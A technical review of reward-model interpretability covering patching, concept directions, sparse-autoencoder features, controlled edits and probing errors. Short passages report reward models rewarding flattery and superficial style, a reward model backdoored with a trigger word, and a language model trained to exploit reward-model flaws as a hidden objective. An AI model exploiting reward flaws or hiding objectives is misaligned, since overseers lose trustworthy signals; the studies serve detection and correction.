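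Skywork relies on nearly the same components in every category. Any two categories share nine or ten of their ten most prominent components, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) hypothesises that reward models develop separate circuits for rare kinds of comparison, but reports no experiments. The overlap in Skywork does not support this hypothesis, though all four categories are common kinds of comparison.

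These results concern models from 2024, and stronger reward models may form their scores differently. *Patterning in Practice* lists an RM-Bench average of 64.7% for this Skywork model and 96.0% for its best successor.

### Attribution against patching

To compare the two measures, Nadaf took the first preference pair in each of three categories and patched all 64 components one at a time. The rank correlations between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect were:

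| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| ArmoRM | −0.28 | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.03 |

These correlations would be strongly positive if attribution were a good guide to causal importance. Three of the negative ones are statistically significant, but that significance applies only to the 64 components on a single pair and doesn't show how much the correlation varies between pairs. One or two extreme components can also change the result. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to large values, is +0.42.

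On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, followed by the one before it at 1.90, but patching them had almost no effect on the score. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, and patching the second changed it by 11.53, though neither had a notable attribution. On the correctness pair, attention components in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

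Nadaf's explanation, which matches the toy network, is that later components compensate for a missing late MLP, while nothing can replace the early layers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because only the final rescaling and the reward head follow the last MLP, so no later layer can compensate for it. Replacing the last MLP's output at the last token should therefore change the score by roughly that MLP's attribution. Consistent with this, McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures agree better in late layers.

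A likelier reason is how the patch handles answers of different lengths. Nadaf describes it as copying activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the chosen answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. The reward head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP would then have no effect, however much the MLP contributes to the score.

The large early effects are also hard to interpret. The two answers contain different words, so after the prompt ends, position 40 of one has little to do with position 40 of the other. Patching the first MLP combines one word's initial vector with output computed for a different word, and every later layer receives the mismatched result. The resulting change of 30 points is nearly five times the average score gap between chosen and rejected helpfulness answers. A patch that transferred only what made the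 rejected answer worse should change the score by about the size of that gap or less. The early layers clearly matter, but the experiment may mostly measure how badly the patch disrupts the network. Nadaf's library can flag patched activations that lie far from normal ones, but this comparison used the plain version of the patch.

Attribution can still predict causal importance poorly, because it leaves out indirect effects by design. How poorly it does so in reward models is unknown, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with more pairs.

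### Concept directions

Nadaf also asked whether familiar concepts lie along w_r. To find a direction for "agreement", for example, the library takes pairs of texts with and without agreement, averages the differences between their hidden states, and rescales the result to length 1. Its cosine with w_r, called its alignment, is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Nadaf then added varying amounts of each direction to the hidden state and measured how fast the reward rose:

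| Concept | Skywork: alignment | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: alignment | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

In Skywork the reward rose nearly linearly, which Nadaf takes as strong evidence that the network represents these concepts as directions. But the library takes the directions from the final layer by default, and a linear change is almost guaranteed there. Adding α times a direction v to the final hidden state changes the score by α(w_r · v), apart from the rescaling, whatever v represents. The Skywork slopes match this, since each is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding alignment. They therefore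 repeat the alignment figures and do not test whether the network uses the concepts. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be a better test.

The alignments for Skywork are well above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. Their meaning is less clear, because the directions for confidence and hedging both point towards higher reward even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The example texts for each concept may share some other property, such as being more elaborate than the texts they are paired with.

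The study's direct tests for bias used only one to three pairs each. Skywork strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, although "agreement" is the concept most aligned with its reward direction. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement with substance and penalises flattery. This is only a guess because it rests on two test pairs, and Fein and colleagues' larger tests found biases involving agreement with the user. The confidence test also used two pairs, and the two models gave opposite results.

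### Tracing a single error

Patching is easier to interpret when the two texts differ in only one place. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) used such pairs to study Themis and Prometheus, two open judges with 32 layers that read a summary and write a rating from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4o insert one error into each summary, such as a wrong name or date, and record which tokens it changed. They used 200 pairs for each of eight kinds of error. They then ran a judge on the faulty summary, replaced one activation at a time with its value from the correct version, and measured how far this moved the rating back toward the original.

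Both judges, Themis and Prometheus, followed a similar sequence. The MLPs in the first few layers registered the error at the changed word. Attention around layers 13 to 15 then carried the information to the last token, though the range of layers was wider in Prometheus. Later MLPs turned it into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, about 80% of the way through the network. The depths were the same on a second set of shorter news summaries.

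The last MLP had a large effect in both judges, unlike in Nadaf's patching test. It strongly supported the final rating in Themis but worked against it in Prometheus. These judges produce their ratings through a vocabulary output layer, so they may differ from models with a reward head. The study also left out pairs in which the error did not change the rating, so its results cover only errors that the judges detected.

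Studies of related models place the important computation at other depths. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) locates a compact evaluating circuit in the middle to late layers of several judges, although in Gemma 3 12B it was entangled with the pathways for general knowledge. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used a small dataset to trace most of the effect of preference training in a 16-layer language model to one middle layer. The models and methods differ too much to say which results would apply to a reward model.

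### Early layers that track length and style

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) studied two models with a reward head. They looked for neurons, the individual numbers computed inside each layer, whose activity at the last token rose or fell with the answer's length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. In both models, the neurons most strongly correlated with these surface properties were mostly in the early layers, except for overlap with the prompt in the larger model.

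A correlated neuron may not affect the score, so the researchers also held selected neurons at their median values for every answer. When they fixed 1.7% of the neurons in the smaller model, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. When they fixed under 0.1% in the larger model, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The first result suggests that some of these neurons influence the score, though only slightly. An early neuron can influence the score through later layers even if its own attribution is zero, as layer 1 does in the toy network.

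## Features found with sparse autoencoders

When Shinoda and colleagues held individual neurons fixed, the accuracy of their reward models changed only slightly. One reason may be that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) describes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes little confusion as long as few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo superposition by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

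### Rewriting a hidden state

The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = b_d + Σ z_i d_i.

Training sets the matrix W_e and the vectors b_e, b_d and d_i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each z_i is the strength of one feature, and d_i is that feature's direction in the hidden state. The training loss is

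loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises active features, so most entries of z end up at zero. TopK, another common design, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the dictionary has five directions, including d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1, 0). For h = (1, 1.3, 1.6), the encoder returns z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2 and zero for the rest. With no bias, the decoder gives (1, 1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is 0.01. Adding 0.1 of d₃ would remove the error, but with λ = 0.2 it would add 0.02 to the penalty. The total loss is therefore lower when the autoencoder uses two directions and leaves a small error than when it uses three to reconstruct h exactly.

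The training data has no labels for the features, so researchers interpret each feature after training by reading the texts that activate it most, or they ask a language model to do this.

### A feature's effect on the score

At the last layer, the reward head is linear, so the score splits into one amount per feature plus a remainder:

r = b + w_r · b_d + Σ z_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · (h − ĥ).

Each feature adds its strength multiplied by w_r · d_i to the score, where w_r · d_i measures how far the feature's direction points along the reward direction. If w_r is (2, −1, 0), feature 1 in the example adds 2 points and feature 2 subtracts 1.2. The reconstruction error subtracts another 0.1, so the score is 0.7. *IR³* (2026) calls this kind of breakdown a reward scorecard and uses it to look for features that raise the score without improving the answer.

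At earlier layers, w_r · d_i misses indirect effects, as attribution does, so researchers ablate the feature instead. They can either subtract the feature's contribution from the hidden state or set the feature to zero and replace the hidden state with the decoder's output. In the example, removing feature 2 gives a score of 1.9 with the first method and 2.0 with the second, because the second also discards the reconstruction error.

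### A reward model built on GPT-J

In an early application in 2024, two researchers studied an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was built from the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on the residual stream at each of six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20).

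Ablating every feature in turn would have taken too much computation. The researchers took the 2,000 preference pairs, out of about 155,000, on which the model's two scores differed most. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect, kept the 300 with the largest estimates, and ablated those one at a time. They then wrote short test replies to check what the features responded to:

| Content of the reply | Effect on the score | Result of ablating the features |
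|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | Closed part of the gap |
| Repeated text | Lower | Two features together closed most of the gap |
| URLs | Lower | Five features did not close the gap |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | Four features removed the gain for some wordings |
| Conceding that the user is right | Higher | Three features removed part of the gain |

Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one chosen reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the rejected reply's score, because the feature was not active there. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored −7.19, lower than the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Ablating the feature accounted for only some of this difference. Punctuation accounted for some of the rest, since replies with a full stop scored better.

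The reward model also gave a correct statement about Paris a higher score when "Thank you. No problem!" came before and after it. Telling users that they were right and the model had been wrong raised the score much further, even on questions with well-known answers, such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. Many features seemed to track less superficial qualities, like correct grammar or staying on topic. Test replies based on other features, such as those for the names of films and famous people, did not behave as expected.

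Readers questioned how much the autoencoders had added. A developer can read high-scoring answers, guess that expressions of thanks raise the score, add "thank you" to an answer and check. The experiment did not include this simpler method as a baseline. One of the researchers replied that an edit usually changes several things at once, as when shortening an answer also deletes its final full stop, and that the features show which reward-relevant properties have appeared or disappeared. This is a reasonable argument for using features alongside edited text, but without a comparison it does not show that features find biases faster or more reliably.

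Another objection was that the features were too crude to represent human preferences. The researchers attributed this largely to the model, which was small, was trained on inconsistent labels and separated chosen from rejected replies poorly. They did not expect a commercial reward model to have the same faults. A reader who counted strings in the training data found that the counts could explain rules such as the penalty for URLs, although many individual pairs contradicted those rules. The reader suggested that the model might use better rules on ordinary replies and fall back on crude ones only for unfamiliar text. The researchers thought this likely for the "thank you" replies, which they believed were absent from the assistant's side of the training data.

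### Scoring through sparse features

The GPT-J autoencoders described a finished reward model. Zhang and colleagues instead made the autoencoder part of the reward model, in a design called SARM. They trained it on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of general text. They used only the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that describe a sentence's content rather than single words. They then discarded the decoder and all the later layers, and computed the score as

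r = Σ w_i z_i,

a weighted sum of the features active at the answer's last token. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. Any score therefore splits exactly into at most 192 amounts, with no reconstruction error.

GPT-4o named the features from the texts that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful actions and advice has −0.00088. Some names are imprecise. The example texts for "ethical considerations" include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions.

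An exact breakdown is informative only to the extent that we know what the features mean, and training may change their meanings. Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder when they train on preference pairs, but they keep training the layers below it. The frozen weights fix which direction in the hidden state activates a feature, but the texts that produce that direction can change. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the lower layers to activate positively weighted features for chosen answers, regardless of why those answers were chosen. A feature that responded to ethical advice in the original language model could come to respond to a tidy layout as well.

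GPT-4o named the features once this training was complete, so the names describe the final reward model. But Zhang and colleagues do not compare the features before and after training, so they do not show whether each one still has a single clear meaning. Their accuracy tests offer indirect evidence. The full design scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.5 when the autoencoder had trained on every token and 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the encoder. The pretrained encoder evidently improves accuracy, but it could do so by providing a good starting point, even if the features' meanings change during training.

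The team also multiplied the weight of one safety feature. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while scores for all other answers barely changed. The formula guarantees that the score changes wherever the feature is active, so the test shows only that the feature was active mainly on the intended answers.

Making SARM interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model trained on the same data with the full depth of Llama 3.1 8B. In tests on a smaller Llama model with 28 layers, reading the features at layer 7 gave a score of 36.2, layer 10 gave 53.6, and layer 14 gave 62.5. Going deeper added less than two points. These results suggest that the late scoring Nadaf found in a standard Skywork model is not necessary, and that half the layers can do nearly as well if they are trained for it.

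### Reading preferences from an unchanged model

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use public autoencoders and leave the language model unchanged, so the features' meanings cannot drift. They count how often each feature is active on chosen and on rejected answers, then keep the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For a new answer, they take the dot product of the hidden state with each of the 256 features' directions. They train only a small network, on about 1,000 preference pairs, to turn the results into a score.

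With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the accuracy on three datasets, covering safety, prompts designed to provoke harm, and truthfulness, depended little on which directions they used:

| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Provocative prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
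| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Using random directions reduced accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. Information about preferences is spread widely enough through the hidden state that an arbitrary sample of directions captures most of it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the 256 selected features are the ones that matter. Using only the features' strengths was also worse than using the whole hidden state, probably because most of the strengths are zero for any one answer.

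The evidence for the selected directions comes from a second test. Liu and colleagues had a policy write new preference pairs, used the reward model to discard doubtful ones, and trained the policy on the rest. The policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher when the reward model used the 256 directions instead of the whole hidden state. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selected directions change less when the text differs from the training data. Their measurements of similarity between the two kinds of text fit this explanation, but the differences in the final scores are small.

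Sparse features can also link a reward model's judgements to its training data. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 32 safety-related features to identify the training pairs that most influenced a reward model's safety judgements. Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the preference data itself.

### Removing ten formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used sparse features to correct existing reward models without retraining them. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting and a plain copy of each with the same words. The team looked for features that were more active on the formatted copies, favouring those whose difference in activity was large on average and varied little between pairs. They selected the ten best across the layers they searched and set them to zero whenever a reward model scored an answer.

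They tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using RM-Bench, whose Hard pairs give the wrong answer the more elaborate style:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork model, before | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork model, after | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Average change, six Llama models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Change, one Gemma model | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 |

Accuracy on Easy pairs fell, as it should after a successful correction, because good formatting no longer helps the right answer as much. Accuracy on Normal pairs, whose styles match, hardly changed. The average accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs across the six models shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so most of the preference for style remained. RM-Bench's elaborate answers are also longer, and removing Markdown features would not correct a preference for length.

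The method replaces hidden states with the decoder's output, so it introduces reconstruction error as well as removing features. In the first ten layers, reconstruction at a single layer shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. This error probably explains little of the improvement. When the team selected features from only 100 pairs of answers, six of the ten features were the same, but the Skywork model gained only 1.4 points on Hard instead of 9.2. The improvement therefore depends largely on a few features and on having enough examples to find them.

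Sun and colleagues searched for formatting features only in layers 0 to 9. The public autoencoders they used were trained on the original Llama model and fitted the reward models badly beyond layer 9. Most of the 100 strongest formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and they conclude that reward models encode formatting near the start of the network. Features that detect asterisks and headings are to be expected in early layers, because the symbols are visible in the input. The model could turn detected formatting into a higher score much later, in layers the search left out.

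Features selected for one model did not transfer cleanly to others. Applying Skywork's ten features to the Tulu 3 reward model raised its accuracy on Hard from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal. Features selected for Tulu left its Normal accuracy almost unchanged. In Tulu, the directions of Skywork's features apparently carry information needed to judge content.

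Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary for this kind of correction. As evidence, they compare their method with a simpler one that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states at each layer. The simpler method reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But it was a weak baseline, because it subtracts the full difference at every layer and from every answer, including plain answers that have no formatting to remove. With this method the Skywork model scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, which suggests that it had started to favour plain answers. A smaller subtraction, or one that removed only the formatting present, would have been a fairer comparison.

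### Preferences that flip

A reward model may rank two answers correctly and then reverse its ranking after a change that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), an ICML conference paper, tested four reward models with three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o paraphrased both answers, repeatedly rewriting the words to which the score was most sensitive.
- The researchers added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.
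- In a model with deliberately corrupted training data, they added the trigger word that the corruption had taught it to obey.

Among pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data that a Llama model from the second Skywork series had ranked correctly, paraphrasing reversed the ranking of 41% and the added phrases reversed 36%. The paper treats all these changes as preserving meaning, which is debatable for the added phrases, since a careful judge could take into account a warning that an answer may be misleading.

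The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the reward models' hidden states, and trained classifiers to tell reversed pairs from unaltered ones. For paraphrases of the harmlessness data, classifiers that used sparse features were right 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 51% to 56%, close to chance, for those that used ordinary hidden states from layer 12.

Part of that success was specific to GPT-4o's rewriting. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, accuracy with sparse features fell from 94.6% to 72.5% for the Skywork Llama model, though ordinary hidden states still did worse, at 53.5%. The sparse features may also have an advantage unrelated to their meaning. Both methods average over all the tokens in an answer, but the autoencoder applies its ReLU before averaging. A feature that is strongly active on one odd word can therefore remain detectable in the average, while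 the same signal would be harder to detect in averaged hidden states.

The researchers also tried to restore the correct rankings. One method suppresses the 200 features whose activity the changes raised most. Another leaves the reward model alone and adds a learned correction, computed from all the sparse features, to its score. They compared these with subtracting an average difference from the ordinary hidden states. For the Skywork Llama model on the harmlessness data, the results were:

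| Method | Paraphrased pairs corrected | Unaltered pairs still correct | Pairs with added phrases corrected | Unaltered pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction from hidden states | 8.0% | 93.2% | 10.3% | 86.5% |
| Suppressing sparse features | 29.5% | 85.8% | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Learned correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |

Neither sparse method repaired most of the paraphrased pairs, and suppressing features broke about one in seven rankings that had been correct. The learned correction worked well on the added phrases and repaired 68.7% of pairs with phrases it had not seen in training. Suppression worked best on the trigger word, restoring 95.1% of the reversed rankings in the corrupted model, compared with 0.8% for ordinary subtraction. A fixed list of features captures more of the effect of a single word than of a paraphrase, because the word activates a few distinctive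 features while the paraphrase makes small changes throughout the answer.

### Traces of the reward in the trained policy

A policy trained on a reward may itself represent what earned that reward. Marks and colleagues looked for such representations in small language models, using tasks where they knew or could approximate the feedback. In the simplest task, each word had a fixed sentiment rating, and the reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to between −10 and 10. They trained policies with PPO, then trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs of the five layers whose MLP weights had changed most, which were mostly late layers.

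Marks and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the feedback from the autoencoders' outputs. They used sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". The target was the distance between the policy's activations for the neutral word and for the positive or negative one, whose sign the researchers supplied. They compared the probe's predictions with the true ratings to look for places where the policy had learned something different from the reward. They report that the features their probes linked to positive feedback were similar to those GPT-4 identified as relevant to the task. The supplied sign limits what the probe can show, because the policy's activations determine only how far a word is from neutral, not whether the policy treats it as good or bad.

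In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether investigators could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. They taught the model about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them, after which it also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded. Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model. Three of them discovered the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders and other methods, such as searching the training data. The result shows that sparse features can help in an investigation, but not that they were necessary, because the teams also had other evidence.

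### How far to trust the features

Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it, and they often have a language model write the name. One formatting feature in SteerRM has an automatically generated description about data structures and functions in programming. But its example texts show that it responds to the underscores and asterisks that mark emphasis, which are common around technical terms. Someone relying on the description alone would not have recognised it as a formatting feature.

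An accurate description of what activates a feature may not describe what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that describes both the text that activates a feature and the effect of changing the feature's strength. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions were not equivalent in meaning for 70.7%. This need not be a fault in the autoencoder, since a network often has to turn one kind of information into another, but it means that a label such as "ethical considerations" cannot by itself explain a reward. There is some reason for optimism about labelling, because the share of new features for which the agent's descriptions passed all the tests rose from 58% to 92% after it learned from its earlier successes.

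Features that separate good answers from bad ones may respond to something else that differs between the two groups. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained autoencoders on high-reward and low-reward reasoning from a language model. The resulting features separated the groups, but the paper focuses on what that separation measures. As its title suggests, a feature could separate the groups by whether a solution is complete, without representing the quality of the reasoning. SparseRM and SAFER both select features by comparing chosen with rejected answers, so the same problem could affect them. SteerRM is better protected because the two versions of each answer in its data differ only in formatting.

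Reconstruction quality also varies with depth and is often worst near the end of the network, where a standard reward model computes its score. SteerRM's public autoencoders failed beyond layer 9 partly because they were trained on a different model. Training autoencoders on the reward model itself avoids that mismatch but does not guarantee a good fit. The GPT-J autoencoders were trained this way, and the one at layer 20 still left much of the variation in the hidden states unexplained. Its creators suspected that late hidden states, especially in a reward model, may not be sums of a few features.

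## Biases found by controlled edits and the directions that carry them

Chosen and rejected answers differ in many ways, so a feature that separates them may respond to any of those differences. Researchers use controlled edits to narrow the possibilities. They change one property of an answer, such as its length or tone, keep the rest as similar as they can, and have the reward model score both versions. The difference between the scores measures the effect of the edit.

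### Five edits compared with human judgement

Rewriting an answer to change one property usually changes others too. A language model asked to add jargon, for example, may also tidy the grammar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. A language model adds the property to the original answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so both texts show the effects of machine rewriting.

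The researchers tested length, lists, jargon, flattering agreement (sycophancy) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. One jargon edit changed an answer from saying that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure to saying that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these judgements with those of three chatbots acting as judges and four reward models trained on the cleaned Skywork data.

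They used two measures:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs_i > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δs_i > 0] − H_i |

Here Δs_i is the edited version's score minus the other version's, 1[Δs_i > 0] is 1 when that difference is positive and 0 otherwise, and H_i is 1 if people preferred the edited version and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the model scores the edited version higher, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. If a model scores the edited version higher in 60 of 100 pairs and the human majority also prefers it in 60, their skews are equal, but they could still disagree on as many as 80 pairs.

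The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models' miscalibration was only 12.6% for lists, but it was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and averaged 39.4% over all five properties. The chatbot judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, in *From Lists to Emojis*, also found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in both human judges and models.

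Some of these preferences match the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but most came from ArmoRM, so the tilt towards lists and jargon may come partly from that model. On the edited pairs, a reward model tended to prefer answers with more of a property, while people slightly tended to prefer those with less (the average correlations between having more of a property and winning were +0.36 and −0.12).

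The researchers then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to include one of the five properties. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. The new pairs always put the property in the rejected answer, so they train a model to score lists lower even where people like them. Before retraining, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so the training overcorrected on these two properties.

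### Learning which edits to try

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five properties in advance, so they could find only biases they already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the edits. This explainer reads a question and two answers that a reward model has scored differently, then writes short guesses about what earned the higher score, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

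To test each guess, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the weaker answer's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03 when the model opened it with a plain statement that cattle cannot fly. Moving the same statement later in the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The removal is the cleaner test here because the addition also improved the accuracy of the weaker answer, which had been muddled about whether cattle have wings.

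The explainer first learns to imitate guesses written by GPT-4o. It then trains with DPO, with guesses that passed both tests as the chosen examples and guesses that did not as the rejected ones. For a reward model built on Llama 3, the shares of guesses that passed both tests were:

| Source of the guesses | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% |
| Explainer after imitation | 32.3% |
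| Explainer after DPO | 48.4% |

Across three reward models and three explainers of different sizes, 38% to 48% of the finished explainers' guesses passed every test. Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, but more than half of the guesses still fail at least one test, so each one needs checking before anyone relies on it.

He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older open reward model, and identified six possible biases. These were padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Replacing "can expect" with "should expect" could apparently raise an answer's score, as could adding "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure that nothing in the question supported.

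The team added these behaviours to rejected answers and trained three reward models on the results. For comparison, it trained the same models on an equal amount of general preference data. Two benchmarks measured resistance to superficial cues:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | General data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: before | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
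| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, second series (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, general data alone produced more than half of each gain. The targeted edits mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the two older models. The newer Skywork model barely changed on either benchmark.

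### Readable, used, and used along one direction

An edit can show that a score responds to a property, but not how the network represents it. Researchers who look inside make three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- A property is readable if a probe can predict it from the hidden states.
- The score uses the property if changing the property changes the score.
- The score uses it along one direction if removing that direction from the hidden states stops the score from responding to the property and leaves other judgements intact.

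A readable property need not affect the score, because the hidden state also holds information in directions at right angles to w_r.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested how well linear classifiers could read six properties from a reward model's final hidden state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained the classifiers without changing the reward models. With two labels per property, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline version of the same Llama model, so large-scale preference training added only about four points. Some classifiers may also have been predicting the more common label, since five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity.

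The team also trained ten of its own reward models and used each to train a policy. For every property, the reward models' probing accuracy correlated with their policies' win rates at above 0.8. But the reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could improve probing accuracy and win rate independently.

Huo and colleagues then tried to identify which properties a particular score relied on. They grouped hidden states into clusters for each property and measured how far a new answer's hidden state lay from the cluster centres. For example, an answer to a question about making a pipe bomb lay close to the harmlessness centres. Some answers lay far from the centres of all six properties. The researchers conclude that the reward model may score these on some other, unknown basis.

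Distance is weak evidence that the score uses a property, because it depends on every direction in the hidden state, including those that w_r ignores. It is more useful for detecting unfamiliar answers. When the team left out distant answers during PPO, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for standard PPO and 54.3% when the team left out the same number of answers at random.

### How a probe reached 95%

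Mistakes in testing can make a property seem far easier to read from a model's hidden states than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study. It examines Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin left the model unchanged and used Anthropic's public comparisons to test whether its hidden states reveal which of two replies a person preferred.

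| Method | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that reads both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe that labels each reply separately | 21.8% | 54.9% |

The small network trained on replies in random order, but in the original test the preferred reply always came first. The network had learned to add an average of 1.26 points to whichever reply came first, so it could pick the preferred reply even when the content slightly favoured the other one. When the preferred reply came second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. The corrected test scores each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did to remedy position bias, so that any constant bonus for the first reply cancels out.

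The linear probes suffered from leakage between training and test data. Each pair supplied two examples for the difference probe, h_chosen − h_rejected and the same vector with its sign reversed. Kirin had split the examples at random, so the test set contained sign-reversed copies of training examples, and a probe that had memorised one would automatically get the other right. For the probe for single replies, leakage lowered accuracy instead. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat that label, so it did worse than chance.

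The second version of the study fixed these faults but introduced another. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, but the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, so 649 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical. The test counted each of these as an error, which lowered the difference probe's accuracy by four to five points.

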